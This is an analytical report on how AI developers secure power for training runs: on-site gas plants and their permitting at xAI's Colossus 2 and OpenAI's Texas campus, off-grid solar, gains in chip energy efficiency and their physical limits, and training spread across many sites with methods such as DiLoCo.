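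Every plant that could emit more than 100 tons also needs a federal operating permit. The owner can apply for it up to a year after the plant starts running, so the permit adds monitoring and fees but little delay.

Holbrook and colleagues give an example of a plant with pollution controls that emits 0.10 grams of nitrogen oxides per kilowatt-hour. At that rate, a 259 MW plant running all year would reach the 250-ton threshold, and a gigawatt site would be well over it. In Dallas and Houston, where the air already fails federal standards, the threshold is 25 tons, which the same equipment would reach at 26 MW.

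Developers can stay below the threshold by accepting a legal limit on how much they run the plant. The developer of Oracle's Project Jupiter in New Mexico applied for two separate gas plants with such limits. One plant could emit 521 tons of nitrogen oxides a year, and the developer asked for a limit of 248.9. The state's regulator thought a limit so close to the threshold was unenforceable, so the developer lowered it to 245. The applications drew 7,155 public comments, and in April 2026 the developer withdrew them and switched to fuel cells that would emit about 37 tons. In August, the state's Supreme Court halted the new permit process. Texas, by contrast, approved a proposed 560 MW fuel-cell plant in 26 days for a fee of $900.

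Getting gas to the site can take even longer than getting the permit. Project Jupiter's pipeline was due in August 2026, but it had no approved route by then. The pipeline company now promises gas by February 2027. Holbrook and colleagues expect it in April or May, and don't expect enough for the whole 2.45 GW plant until mid-2028. Getting gas is also easier in Texas, where a pipeline that stays inside the state mainly needs approval from one state agency, and some developers build their own pipelines.

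The generators also need transformers and switchgear, which have long waits too, and skilled workers to install everything. SemiAnalysis estimates that American data center construction will be short 288,000 workers in 2027. Combined-cycle plants need boilermakers, and the United States has only about 10,200 of them. Engines don't need boilermakers but do need many electricians, so a data center project and its on-site engine plant compete for the same workers.

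Once everything is running, the operator has to keep the voltage and frequency steady. Generators on a public grid turn in step, and together they are so heavy that one customer's demand barely affects their speed. An isolated plant has only its own generators, and a training run's demand can jump within milliseconds, as SemiAnalysis describes, before they can respond by burning more fuel. The generators then slow down, and frequency and voltage can drop. If either drops too far, protective switches disconnect equipment. When demand suddenly falls, the generators speed up, and frequency and voltage can rise.

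At Colossus 1, demand jumped by 10 to 20 MW several times a second. Such swings can twist and wear out the shafts that connect turbines to their generators. xAI responded by installing 150 MW of Tesla batteries, which absorb or supply power almost instantly. The gas company Liberty Energy says that battery capacity at its customers' data centers averages half that of the gas generators. The swings can also cause pollution, which permits have to allow for, because a turbine's low-emission burners work properly only above about half power.

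### Colossus 2 and its plant in Mississippi

xAI, now part of SpaceX, bought a warehouse in Memphis for its second data center on March 7, 2025. By late August, the site had about 200 MW of cooling, according to SemiAnalysis, and by June 2026 it had 946 MW of IT power on Epoch AI's estimate. The whole project took 15 months. That is within the normal time for constructing a large data center, so finding the power seems to have caused little delay.

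xAI put the power plant in another state to make this possible. The turbines at Colossus 1 had caused a fight in Memphis, where local officials gave xAI a permit to run some of them until 2027 and opponents went to court over others that had none. In July 2025, an xAI affiliate bought a former Duke Energy site in Southaven, Mississippi, for the new plant. The state's Permit Board voted unanimously in March 2026 for the permanent version, which has 41 turbines.

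A federal court is considering a challenge to the exemption that let the plant's first, trailer-mounted turbines run without an air permit. Federal rules exempt portable engines that stay on a site for less than 12 months, but Holbrook and colleagues say this doesn't extend to turbines of more than about 1 MW, and the Environmental Protection Agency confirmed this in January 2026. Mississippi relied on a state rule instead. A ruling against the state may not change much at Colossus 2, because the permanent plant now has its own permit, but it would make it harder for other projects to use the same approach.

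The permanent plant has a capacity of 1.2 GW, and Colossus 2 needs 1.1 to 1.3 GW for computing, cooling and other overhead. That leaves little or nothing in reserve, and the expansion due in February 2027 will need more power. Pandey and colleagues report that xAI has ordered 1.9 GW of large turbines from Doosan, a Korean manufacturer that only recently entered this market.

### OpenAI's off-grid campus in Texas

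In October 2025, OpenAI and Oracle ordered the gas engines for the off-grid campus in Shackelford County, Texas, in what was then the largest order ever placed for on-site gas power. In September 2026, Holbrook and colleagues expected the campus to start operating soon, about a year after the order. Even if only the first part opened then, that would be far less time than it takes to get a large turbine.

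The plan at the time was for 2.3 GW of generators, 64% more than the 1.4 GW of computing. The extra capacity was mostly to run the cooling on the hottest days. Because each engine supplies only about 0.2% of the total, losing one hardly matters. The drawback is upkeep, since mechanics will have to do about 40 services a week if each engine needs minor servicing every 2,000 hours.

VoltaGrid, which runs the plant, adds synchronous condensers to its engines, heavy spinning machines that help steady the supply when demand changes suddenly. Holbrook and colleagues, who are generally optimistic about on-site power, acknowledge that the industry has never done many of these things at this scale or speed. A fault in the gas supply or control system could also affect hundreds of engines at once, and spare engines would not help.

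### Solar power without a grid

A solar and battery plant needs no gas pipeline and avoids most air permitting, which is much of the appeal of the Offgrid AI proposal.

The best working example is a small data center in Sparks, Nevada. The developer Crusoe and the battery company Redwood Materials have run it since June 2025 on 12 MW of solar panels and 63 megawatt-hours (MWh) of used car batteries, with the grid as backup. Crusoe reported that power was available 99.2% of the time over seven months. At that rate, the data center would be without power for about 70 hours a year, which is acceptable for training if the operator has time to save the model before the power goes out.

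A gigawatt site uses 24 GWh a day. If solar panels in a sunny place average a quarter of their rated output, the site would need 4 GW of them, covering roughly 100 square kilometers. Running for 16 hours without strong sun would take 16 GWh of batteries, about 250 times the storage in Sparks. Long cloudy spells would require either more panels and batteries or a backup gas plant, which would again need a permit and a pipeline.

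Solar networks also handle short circuits badly. On an ordinary network, a short circuit draws a surge of current that trips a breaker and isolates the fault. Engines and turbines can briefly supply five to ten times their rated current, but the electronics that connect panels and batteries allow only about 1.2 to 2 times, so the breaker may not trip. Synchronous condensers can supply the missing surge, at extra cost.

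Horton objects to off-grid solar at this scale because of the five-year wait for high-voltage transformers. That wait would delay gas plants too, yet Colossus 2 reached almost a gigawatt in 15 months. Its builders must have obtained transformers much sooner or used smaller, more standard ones, so the wait is not inevitable for a private network of this size.

The objection is more serious for solar, because power from panels spread over 100 square kilometers has to travel much farther than power from engines beside the building, and longer distances require higher voltages. A developer might avoid the problem by building ten separate 100 MW networks and linking only the computers. Horton agrees that solar could work at 100 MW. Each network would need its own reserves, and nobody has tried this design for a large training cluster.

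### The order book and the plants that run

Binding orders for on-site AI power total 75 GW, but Holbrook and colleagues expect only about 3 GW of American computing capacity to run on it by the end of 2026. Both figures come from SemiAnalysis' *Energy Model*. SemiAnalysis has reasons to want the boom to be real, because it sells the model to investors, developers and utilities and was early in predicting that on-site gas would become the main answer to the power shortage.

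The gap between the 75 GW of orders and the 3 GW in use is smaller than it looks, because the orders are for generators and the 3 GW is computing capacity. At Shackelford's ratio of generators to computers, 75 GW of generators would support about 46 GW of computing, so about one fifteenth of the ordered capacity would be in use. Most of the orders are also recent. Buyers placed more than a quarter of them in the second quarter of 2026, and engines ordered then would normally arrive between mid-2027 and mid-2028.

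Other evidence supports the 3 GW figure better than the 75 GW figure for orders. Colossus 2 alone accounts for almost a third of the 3 GW, according to Epoch AI's satellite-based estimate. Outside estimates related to the orders measure different things. Jefferies expects manufacturers of on-site equipment to produce about 46 GW a year worldwide by 2030, up from about 21 GW in 2025, so they could plausibly fill 75 GW of orders within a few years. A year ago, according to S&P Global, Jefferies estimated the data center market for small gas turbines at only 8 to 10 GW through 2030. Arshad reports that the insurance broker Howden calculated that data centers would need about 110 GW of off-grid power by 2030 to keep their share of grid capacity steady, and considered that unlikely.

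A binding order shows that someone has paid for a generator, but a working plant requires much more. At the Nexus campus in Hubbard, Texas, the developer has applied for an air permit for 5,230 MW of generators but has contracted only enough gas for about 750 MW. Horton cites an April 2026 Bloomberg finding that builders had started work on only a third of the 12 GW of data center campuses planned for the year. When a project fails, though, its generators can go to another site, so the total power available to AI should fall by less than the number of canceled projects suggests.

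Holbrook and colleagues expect on-site power to at least double each year for several years. Doubling from 3 GW would give 12 GW of computing by the end of 2028 and 48 GW by the end of 2030. In June, Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues had raised the possibility of more than 40 GW by 2028, which would require on-site power to grow more than 3.6-fold a year. Annual doubling looks more realistic because so many projects have already had trouble with permits and pipelines.

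The middle estimate for a frontier training run in 2030 is 9 GW. If only a fifth of the 75 GW of generators on order were built, their 15 GW could power such a run. But they would be at many different sites, so the developer would have to split the run between them.

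## How far more efficient chips stretch a fixed power supply

A developer whose power supply has stopped growing can still get more compute by replacing old chips with ones that do more arithmetic per watt. This efficiency has improved by 26% to 40% a year, depending on which chips researchers count. At those rates, the same gigawatt would support 2.5 to 3.8 times as much training compute after four years. If training compute kept to its trend of growing fourfold each year, it would grow about 250-fold in that time.

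### How fast efficiency improves

The 40% figure describes the leading AI chips. Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) divides top speed in 16-bit arithmetic by power use and finds that the result doubles every two years. An H100 performs up to 1.4 × 10¹² FLOP/s per watt, counting only the chip's own 700 watts and not cooling or the rest of the server. The version of this estimate that EPRI used in 2025 is based on only nine widely used chips since 2019, so the true rate could be from 30% to 60%.

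The 26% figure comes from a 2023 study of about 47 graphics chips from 2010 to 2023 by Marius Hobbhahn and colleagues. Because they had more data, their uncertainty range is much narrower, at 23% to 29%. But their sample is less selective and may understate progress in the chips that matter most for AI. In *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) say an early version of the study measured the trend in 32-bit arithmetic. If the 26% figure is also for 32-bit arithmetic, it misses much of the gain from the circuits chipmakers have added for the lower-precision calculations used in AI.

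Comparisons of individual chips don't show which rate is better. Nvidia's Blackwell-generation B200 does about 60% more 16-bit arithmetic per watt than the H100, from the generation before. The two chips came out two years apart, so EPRI puts the gain at 27% a year. Google's sixth-generation TPU, its own AI chip, is 67% more energy-efficient than the TPU v5e, which came out 13 months earlier.

Both rates also fit the longer history of computing. Operations per joule doubled every 1.6 years from 1950 to 2000, a trend known as Koomey's law, and have doubled every 2.6 years since then, or grown about 30% a year.

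### Where the gains come from

Arithmetic accounts for a small share of a chip's energy use. Ho and colleagues estimate that a 16-bit operation takes about 150 femtojoules (a femtojoule is 10⁻¹⁵ joules). An H100 at full speed uses about 700 femtojoules per operation in total. Fetching one bit from memory takes about 5,000 femtojoules, and the chip keeps its total per operation far lower only by reusing each number many times. Much of the progress in efficiency therefore comes from moving less data over shorter distances.

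Smaller transistors save energy because the wires between them are shorter and they can run at lower voltages. The energy needed to charge a wire rises with its length and with the square of the voltage. Chipmakers have repeated this improvement for decades, but the industry's 2022 roadmap projects little more of it. The spacing between transistors would shrink only from 48 to 38 nanometers by 2037, and the voltage would fall from about 0.7 to 0.6 volts. Together, these changes would cut the energy used by wires by a factor of 1.7, which is less than two years of progress at 40% a year. Ho and colleagues call the roadmap pessimistic about spacing and think much smaller transistors are physically possible.

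Specialized circuits save energy by cutting overhead. An ordinary processor uses a lot of energy fetching and decoding instructions, while an AI chip can control a large block of multipliers with one instruction. Ho and colleagues estimate that the H100 still has about ten times as many transistors per operation as a bare multiplier needs. Designers can keep trimming this excess, but only so far, and each cut makes the chip good at fewer things.

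Some of the largest gains in chip efficiency have come from using less precise numbers. A chip that works with 8-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones moves half as much data and can use smaller multipliers, so its top speed roughly doubles at the same power. Going from 8 bits to 4 can double it again. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, has already trained a model partly in 8-bit numbers. But rounding errors grow with each cut in precision, and developers may need more training or lower utilization to make up for them. Even if training worked at any precision, 4-bit numbers could be halved only twice more before reaching 1 bit.

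Liquid cooling reduces the power used by fans and refrigeration. Nvidia's newest systems can use water as warm as 45°C (Ibarra, Shan and Nishball, 2026, *Vera Rubin NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72?*), so a data center designed for them could do without chillers. These savings are limited because power usage effectiveness (PUE), the ratio of a data center's total energy use to the energy its computers use, cannot fall below 1.0. EPRI cites an industry average PUE of 1.55 in 2022, down from 2.2 in 2010, and Google reports 1.1.

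Better utilization would also raise the useful work per watt, though EPRI found no clear trend in utilization over time. Engineers keep improving the software, but larger clusters make it harder to keep every chip busy.

| Source of the gain | Room left | Can developers repeat it? |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller transistors and lower voltage | 1.7-fold in wire energy by 2037 on the industry roadmap, possibly much more | Yes, but more slowly than before |
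| Specialized circuits | up to about 10-fold | Yes, until the overhead is gone |
| Less precise numbers | about 2-fold per halving | A few times at most |
| Less power for other server parts | under 2-fold | No |
| Less cooling and electrical loss | 1.4-fold for a site with a PUE of 1.4 | No |
| Higher utilization | 2.5-fold for a run at 40% | No |

The one-off gains could still matter a great deal to a developer short of power. Switching from 8-bit to 4-bit training, raising utilization from 40% to 50% and lowering PUE from 1.4 to 1.2 would together multiply its compute by 2.9, as much as three years of improvements in chip efficiency would. But nobody knows yet whether 4-bit training works that well at the frontier.

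### The chips of 2026

Nvidia's latest generation, Rubin, performs best with low-precision numbers. Ibarra and colleagues report that its matrix circuits handle twice as much 8-bit and 4-bit arithmetic as Blackwell's. Hashrate Index puts the whole chip's speed in 4-bit training at 3.5 times Blackwell's, and its power at 1.8 to 2.3 kilowatts. A Blackwell chip in a GB200 system is rated at 1.2 kilowatts. Rubin therefore does 1.8 to 2.3 times as much 4-bit training per watt, a gain of 35% to 53% a year over the two years between the generations.

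The upper power figure includes a late increase of 500 watts. Nvidia reportedly made it to speed up the chip, according to Tom's Hardware, because large customers care more about the performance of a whole system. A faster chip suits a buyer who wants to do the same job with fewer chips, but a buyer with a fixed power supply might prefer more chips running slower, since higher speeds usually need higher voltages and so more energy per operation.

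Nvidia's *Up to 30x More Work Per Watt* reports that Rubin produces 30 times as many tokens per megawatt as the GB300, an improved Blackwell system, when running AI coding agents. That figure is for inference, and training is unlikely to gain nearly as much. Nvidia also said the B200 was 25 times as efficient as the H100 on some inference tasks, but the gain in peak arithmetic per watt, which EPRI considers the right comparison for training, was the 60% mentioned above.

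Ibarra and colleagues show how much such results depend on the test. They compared Rubin with Blackwell systems on the same model, using measurements from the cloud company CoreWeave. When each user received up to 100 tokens a second, Rubin produced about twice as many tokens per megawatt as the GB300. At 200 tokens a second, it produced about four times as many. Compared with a GB200 running software from 2025, Rubin produced ten times as many at 150 tokens a second, partly because Blackwell's software has improved a lot since then.

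The twofold result is probably the best guide to training, because at low speeds a chip serves many users at once and spends more of its time on arithmetic, as it does in training. At high speeds it spends more time waiting for memory, and Rubin's memory is 2.8 times as fast as the improved Blackwell chip's.

Google's gains raise a similar question about precision. Vahdat's *Our eighth generation TPUs* announced separate chips for training and inference. Google says the new family delivers twice the performance per watt of its predecessor, Ironwood. ITPro's *Google Cloud announces eighth-generation TPUs, boasting AI training and inference leaps* attributes this partly to better liquid cooling. According to StorageReview, a full system of 9,600 training chips performs 1.21 × 10²⁰ FLOP/s in 4-bit arithmetic, nearly three times as much as an Ironwood system.

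The Energy Mag reports that support for 4-bit numbers doubles the training chip's speed. Without it, the new system would be less than 1.5 times as fast as the old one. If Google's figure for performance per watt also compares 4-bit arithmetic with 8-bit, the change in number format could account for the entire doubling in performance per watt. The next generation of chips may not get a similar gain from changing number formats.

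An annual efficiency gain of 40% therefore looks reasonable for the next few years, while developers adopt 4-bit training. After that, a gain closer to 26% is a safer assumption.

### Compute growth when power stands still

EPRI's formula for forecasting power can also be used to estimate how much each factor has added to compute. In one example, compute grows fourfold a year, efficiency 1.4-fold and the length of runs 1.26-fold, so power has to grow 2.27-fold. Fourfold growth is two doublings a year, of which about 1.2 come from power, 0.5 from efficiency and 0.3 from longer runs. On these figures, better chips have provided about a quarter of the growth in compute, and more power has provided well over half.

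If power stopped growing, the other two factors would still raise compute 1.76-fold a year for as long as runs kept lengthening at the old rate. With the slower lengthening that EPRI expects, about 15% a year, the figure is 1.6. Once runs are as long as developers will tolerate, only the chips are left, and compute grows 1.4-fold a year. (Better training algorithms would add to the results, but the formula counts only operations.)

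Epoch AI's data on individual data centers give only weak support for the last figure. The highest computing capacity at any one site doubles every seven months and the highest power every ten, which implies that computing capacity per unit of power grows by a factor of 1.43 a year. But Epoch AI calculates most sites' computing capacity from their power and the efficiency of the chips they probably contain, so this result largely reflects the efficiency it assumed. The site with the most computing capacity is also sometimes not the one with the most power, and both growth rates are too uncertain for their ratio to distinguish 26% from 40%.

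xAI's two Memphis sites provide a better test, because the company disclosed the types and numbers of their chips. In February 2025, Colossus 1 had 200,000 H100-equivalents on 278 MW of IT power, or about 720 per megawatt. Colossus 2 reached 1.1 million on 946 MW in mid-2026, or about 1,160 per megawatt. That is a gain of about 60% in 16 months, or a little over 40% a year. Two sites can't establish a trend, but they do show that operators are getting these gains in practice.

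Between June 2025 and March 2026, IT power at Amazon's New Carlisle site rose from 398 to 910 MW, and its computing capacity rose from 300,000 to 690,000 H100-equivalents. Capacity per megawatt hardly changed, apparently because Amazon kept installing similar chips. Without more efficient chips, the site would have gained almost no computing capacity if its power supply had stayed at 398 MW.

Computing growth at fixed power therefore depends on replacing old chips, which owners have had little reason to do. Ho and colleagues calculate that an H100 bought for $30,000 in 2023 would use only about $3,000 of electricity in five years, so it makes sense to keep it running and add new chips beside it as long as power is plentiful. Once power is fixed, the old chip takes up electricity that a new one would use more efficiently. If efficiency improves by 40% a year, a replacement four years newer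 would do almost four times as much work with the same power.

An owner could replace a fifth of the site's chips each year. Once this routine is established, compute grows as fast as chip efficiency, though the site has only 57% of the compute it would have if all its chips were the newest. At $20 billion for a gigawatt's worth of chips, the older estimate that Asterisk gives, replacing a fifth of them costs about $4 billion a year. That is a tenth of the annual revenue that Nvidia's chief executive expects from such a site.

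The building can be a bigger obstacle than the price. Nvidia's Rubin Ultra rack, due in the second half of 2027, will hold 144 chips and draw 600 kilowatts, according to Hashrate Index. An older data center may have enough total power for these racks but lack the wiring and cooling for so much power in one place. The owner would then have to take part of the site out of service for a while to rebuild it.

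### How much room physics leaves

Physics sets a minimum on the energy that computing uses. Landauer's principle holds that erasing one bit of information releases at least kT ln 2 of heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature. At room temperature this is about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules. An H100 uses about 250 million times as much energy for each 16-bit operation.

Real chips can't get close to this limit. An operation involves many transistors, and each needs perhaps 10 to 100 times the minimum energy to keep random heat from flipping its bits. The wires need energy too. Ho and colleagues estimated how efficient a chip could become with CMOS, the standard technology for digital chips, by adding the two costs together:

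energy per operation = (energy per switch × switches) + (capacitance per meter × wire length × wires × voltage²)

Capacitance is the amount of charge a wire takes up for each volt. For the first part, they assumed that each switch would take between 3 × 10⁻²⁰ and 10⁻¹⁸ joules. A simple 4-bit multiplier has about 300 transistors, of which roughly a tenth switch at a time, so an operation needs at least 30 switches. They allowed for up to 3,000 to cover control circuits. For the wires, they considered lengths from 12.5 to 190 nanometers and voltages from 0.1 to 0.6. (The paper gives the Landauer minimum as 4 × 10⁻²¹ joules, which is kT without the ln 2, but the ranges are far too wide for this to matter.)

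They then drew random values from these ranges many times. The central result was 4.7 × 10¹⁵ 4-bit operations per joule. The energy a multiplier needs grows roughly with the square of the number of bits, so a 16-bit operation needs about 16 times as much energy as a 4-bit one. At 16 bits, the result is therefore 2.9 × 10¹⁴ operations per joule, or 207 times the H100's efficiency. In a summary of the paper, Ho and colleagues give a range of 50 to 1,000 times.

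The table shows when chips would reach these limits if efficiency kept improving at a constant rate from the H100's release in late 2022.

| Limit relative to the H100 | At 40% a year | At 26% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 50 times | 2034 | 2039 |
| 207 times | 2038 | 2045 |
| 1,000 times | 2043 | 2052 |

Even the lowest limit is too distant to affect the forecasts for 2030, but progress will probably slow well before it stops, as it did around 2000. Sandia National Laboratories' *Limits of CMOS and Prospects for Adiabatic/Reversible CMOS* (2023) describes conventional chips as fast approaching their practical limits. This is compatible with a 207-fold gap because Ho and colleagues considered what physics allows, and their most favorable values for voltage and wire length are far beyond anything on the industry's roadmap. Their estimate is therefore better evidence that further progress is possible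 than that it will happen.

The limits also apply only to chips that work much like today's. Ho and colleagues left out optical links, chips that calculate inside their memory, and reversible computing, which recovers the energy in a circuit instead of releasing it as heat. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* estimates that efficiency could improve about a hundredfold with current technology and a millionfold with technology that approaches Landauer's limit. Reversible computing could in principle go further, but it would require very different circuits, and nobody has built a large AI chip with it.

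With chips 207 times as efficient as the H100, a 1 GW site could perform about 4 × 10²⁹ FLOP in 100 days. That is twice the trend projection for the largest training run of 2030, but if efficiency improved by 40% a year, chips would not reach that level until 2038.

### Whether developers spend the savings

A common objection is that efficiency never reduces electricity use, because people respond by doing more computing. Economists call this a rebound. The classic example is William Stanley Jevons's 1865 argument that better steam engines would increase Britain's coal consumption.

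Epoch AI finds that the power needed for frontier training has doubled annually even as chips improved. That is consistent with efficiency gains raising power use, but doesn't prove that they did. Electricity is such a small part of the cost of training that using less of it makes training only slightly cheaper. The better models that larger runs produce have given developers a stronger reason to expand.

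EPRI considers two possible effects of a breakthrough in efficiency. Developers might train even larger models, especially if power is limiting them. But compute has grown at a fairly steady rate through many changes in the industry, and larger runs also need more data and preliminary experiments, which take time to prepare even when the chips are ready. If that preparation sets the pace, better chips would save some power. Compute has grown fourfold a year, and runs have lengthened by 26% a year. Without efficiency gains, power would have had to grow about 3.2-fold a year instead of 2.3-fold.

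The rebound argument gives good reason to doubt that better chips will end the power shortage, but much less reason to doubt that they will soften its effects. A rebound increases electricity use only if someone can supply more electricity. If a developer limited to 1 GW installs chips that are 40% more efficient, it will still use the whole gigawatt. The rebound is then complete, but the developer gets what it wants, which is 40% more compute from the same power.

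But training may not get all of the extra compute. Suppose a developer divides 1 GW equally between training and inference, then replaces its chips with ones twice as efficient. If customers want the same number of tokens as before, inference needs only 250 MW, and training compute triples. If they want four times as many, inference could use the entire gigawatt. That increase is plausible because NVIDIA cites data showing that agents use 15 times as many tokens as a simple chat request. The developer could still protect its training runs by raising prices or limiting use, at the cost of some revenue.

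## Spreading one training run over many sites

A developer who can't get several gigawatts at one site may be able to get a few hundred megawatts at each of a dozen sites and train one model across all of them. Engineers call this distributed training. The difficulty is communication, because links between distant sites are usually slower than links inside a building.

*Agora* (2026), a paper on training over the internet, states that conventional training depends on a very fast network with a fixed layout, identical chips and hardware that rarely fails. These conditions are easier to meet on one site, which also needs only one set of permits and can run any future training method, including those that need more communication than today's.

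### What the sites have to exchange

In each step of training, the model processes a batch of text, which can contain millions of tokens. Software then calculates the gradient, a list with one number for each parameter. Each number gives the direction and relative size of the change that would reduce the model's errors. The software adjusts every parameter accordingly and moves on to the next batch.

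A developer can split a run by putting a full copy of the model at each site and dividing every batch of text among the sites. Each site calculates a gradient from its share. The sites then synchronize by combining their gradients, and all make the same adjustment, so their copies stay identical. The resulting model is essentially the same as one trained at a single site, but no site can finish a step until synchronization is complete.

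Larger batches would mean fewer exchanges, but only up to a point. A larger batch gives a more accurate gradient, but beyond what researchers call the critical batch size, adding text improves the gradient very little, so the developer would use extra compute for little benefit.

### A 10 GW run across 23 sites

Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?*, published in October 2025, sets out a design for a 10 GW run. The researchers looked for large American gas plants that stood idle much of the time in 2024, and chose 23 between Illinois, New Jersey and Georgia. Together the plants have 10 GW to spare, with roughly 300 to 800 MW at each. The plant with the most spare capacity, Rock Springs in Maryland, generates only 2% of what it could in a year.

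In the design, each plant has a data center nearby, and a 4,800 km ring of optical fiber connects the data centers. Together the data centers hold 3.7 million of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which could perform 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP in 100 days. The researchers imagined a model with 72 trillion parameters, trained on 2,000 trillion tokens. They put the critical batch size at 1.1 billion tokens, so the run would take about 1.8 million steps of 4.8 seconds each.

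The time for one synchronization depends on the amount of data and the length of the ring. The sites pass pieces of the gradient around in both directions, adding their own numbers along the way, so each link carries about one full gradient each way. At 16 bits per number, a link of 6 petabits (6 × 10¹⁵ bits) per second and a delay of 5 microseconds per kilometer, the calculation is:

synchronization time = parameters × bits per number ÷ bandwidth + ring length × delay per kilometer

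(72 × 10¹² × 16) ÷ (6 × 10¹⁵) + 4,800 × 0.000005 = 0.192 + 0.024 ≈ 0.22 seconds

That is about 4.5% of a step. Even if the chips were idle during the exchange, it would add less than five days to the run. In practice, sites can start sending the first parts of the gradient while they are still calculating the rest.

The table repeats the calculation for other links.

| Bandwidth of each link | Time per synchronization | Added to a 100-day run |
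|---|---|---|
| 10 gigabits per second, a business internet connection | 32 hours | about 6,600 years |
| 200 terabits per second, a large transatlantic cable | 5.8 seconds | about 120 days |
| 6 petabits per second, the design | 0.22 seconds | 4.6 days |
| 48 petabits per second | 0.05 seconds | 1 day |

Distance matters much less than bandwidth. Doubling the length of the ring would add only half a day, so the sites could be almost anywhere in the country if the links were fast enough.

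Epoch AI estimates the network would cost $410 million, with $290 million for laying fiber and $120 million for switches. The data centers would cost about $90 billion and the racks of chips another $150 billion. The network estimate seems to leave out the transceivers that turn electrical signals into light. The network would need about 345,000 of them, since each link has 7,500 channels and each channel needs a transceiver at both ends. Even at $10,000 apiece, they would cost $3.5 billion, or 1.5% of the combined cost of the data centers and chips.

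Despite the low cost of spreading a run over many sites, Epoch AI expects companies to build multi-gigawatt campuses first. A network of sites has more things that can fail and makes the run harder to manage. The owner also has to deal with regulators, builders and utilities in many places. Epoch AI expects companies to split runs mainly above 10 GW, using sites of a few hundred megawatts to a few gigawatts.

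Later developments support that order. The study noted that no planned AI data center had more than 1 GW of off-grid power, and used this as an argument for smaller sites. A year later, Colossus 2 had a permit for a 1.2 GW plant, and OpenAI's Texas campus was close to starting up with a larger one.

### Exchanging results less often

Developers without a dedicated network can let each site work alone for longer. The best-known method is DiLoCo, short for Distributed Low-Communication, which Google DeepMind researchers introduced in 2023. Every site starts with the same parameters and trains on its own data for a fixed number of steps, H. The sites then compare their new parameters with the old ones and average the differences:

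average change = (1 ÷ number of sites) × sum over sites of (old parameters − site's new parameters)

A second optimizer uses this average to update the shared model. It applies momentum, which carries over part of the previous updates and works much better than simply averaging the sites' models. All sites then start again from the updated parameters. With H = 500, they exchange data 500 times less often than if they synchronized after every step.

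A later version, Streaming DiLoCo, divides the model into fragments and sends them at different times while the chips keep working. This avoids a burst of traffic every H steps. In the 10 GW design, sending one of 24 fragments at each step would need about 10 terabits per second instead of 6 petabits. One pair of fibers could carry that, instead of the roughly 120 pairs in the original design.

But the copies drift apart between exchanges, so the result is no longer equivalent to ordinary training. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) cites experiments in which going from one site to eight had the same effect as cutting compute by a factor of 1.5. Extending that pattern to 23 sites gives a factor of about 1.8. A company that can afford fiber would do much better to synchronize at every step and accept a delay of less than 5%.

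Newer results from Google are more favorable. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes a version in which groups of chips never wait for each other. A central program collects fragments from whichever groups are ready, gives more weight to groups that have processed more text, and sends back the combined result. A group that fails can rejoin later.

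They trained a model with 5 billion parameters on a trillion tokens, using eight such groups. It scored 69.8 on text tests, compared with 70.1 for conventional training, and did equally well on images. In the same paper, raising the text score by ten points took about 20 times as much compute, so losing a factor of 1.5 in compute, as the older experiments implied, should have lowered the score by more than one point. The actual drop of 0.3 points suggests that the new method loses less compute than that, at least with eight groups and a small model.

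*Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) reports that Google also used the method to train a 12-billion-parameter model across four US regions, over links of only 2 to 5 gigabits per second. Training was more than 20 times faster than with conventional synchronization.

Other experiments have had mixed results. *There's a catch with smaller AI data centers* (Lorica, 2026) describes a model of about 32 billion parameters that the company Core Automation trained on clusters 9,000 miles apart, in the United States and Asia. The company reported slightly better results than its baseline. *Cross-Facility LLM Pre-training on HPC* (2026) linked three supercomputers and produced a clearly worse model, with a perplexity (a measure of how uncertain a model is about the next token) of 34.7, compared with 28.2 for centralized training. This was a small proof of concept on three unlike machines, so it is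 better evidence of how easily such a run can go wrong than of what a large developer could achieve.

*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest run of this kind for which researchers have published full details. Participants, who earned rewards for contributing computing power, trained a 72-billion-parameter model on 1.1 trillion tokens over ordinary internet connections. They exchanged results every 30 steps and sent only 64 of every 4,096 numbers, using 14 bits for each number and its position among the 4,096, instead of the usual 32 bits per number. Together, these reductions made each exchange 146 times smaller. Participants saved the numbers they left out of one exchange and added them to the next.

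The model scored 67.1% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, against 65.6% for Meta's Llama 2 70B, but did worse than Llama 2 on several tests of common sense. Llama 2 came out in 2023, and differences in training data could explain either result. The run used about 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP, one eightieth of the compute for Llama 3.1 405B. Nobody has shown publicly that low-communication methods preserve model quality at frontier scale.

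### Failures and pauses

Large developers have another reason to want looser links, which is that any interruption could hold up the whole run. *Inside Prometheus* (Lee, Bayani and colleagues, 2026) reports that Meta's cluster in New Albany, Ohio, now averages one interruption per 54,000 chip-hours. At that rate, the million chips Meta plans for the site would have one about every three minutes.

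In Google's simulation of 1.2 million chips, Douillard and colleagues found that splitting the cluster into eight independent groups raised the share of available time spent on useful work from 58% to 88%. But they assumed that each chip fails once a year, about six times as often as Meta's experience implies. At Meta's rate, a million chips would have about as many failures as 160,000 chips in the simulation. In the nearest simulated case, with 150,000 chips, the gain was smaller, from 88% to 98%.

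The same flexibility would help sites that agree to cut their power use at peak times. If each of 23 sites paused for 22 hours a year, all at different times, and each pause stopped the entire run, the developer would lose 21 days of training a year. If the other sites kept training during each pause, the developer would lose less than one day's worth of work. Even with conventional synchronization, a developer could avoid much of the loss by giving a paused site's share of each batch to the others.

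### Reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning is easier to split across sites than pre-training. Developers use it mainly after pre-training, to improve a model's reasoning and its ability to carry out tasks. The model makes many attempts at a problem, software scores them, and training makes the better attempts more likely.

Generating the attempts takes much of the computing time, and each site can do it without exchanging data with the others. An attempt of 10,000 tokens takes up only about 40 kilobytes, compared with 64 gigabytes for one gradient of a 32-billion-parameter model. The sites that generate attempts need updated copies of the model, but these can arrive late. Epoch AI notes that developers often generate attempts with a version two to five updates old, so the chips can keep working until a new copy arrives.

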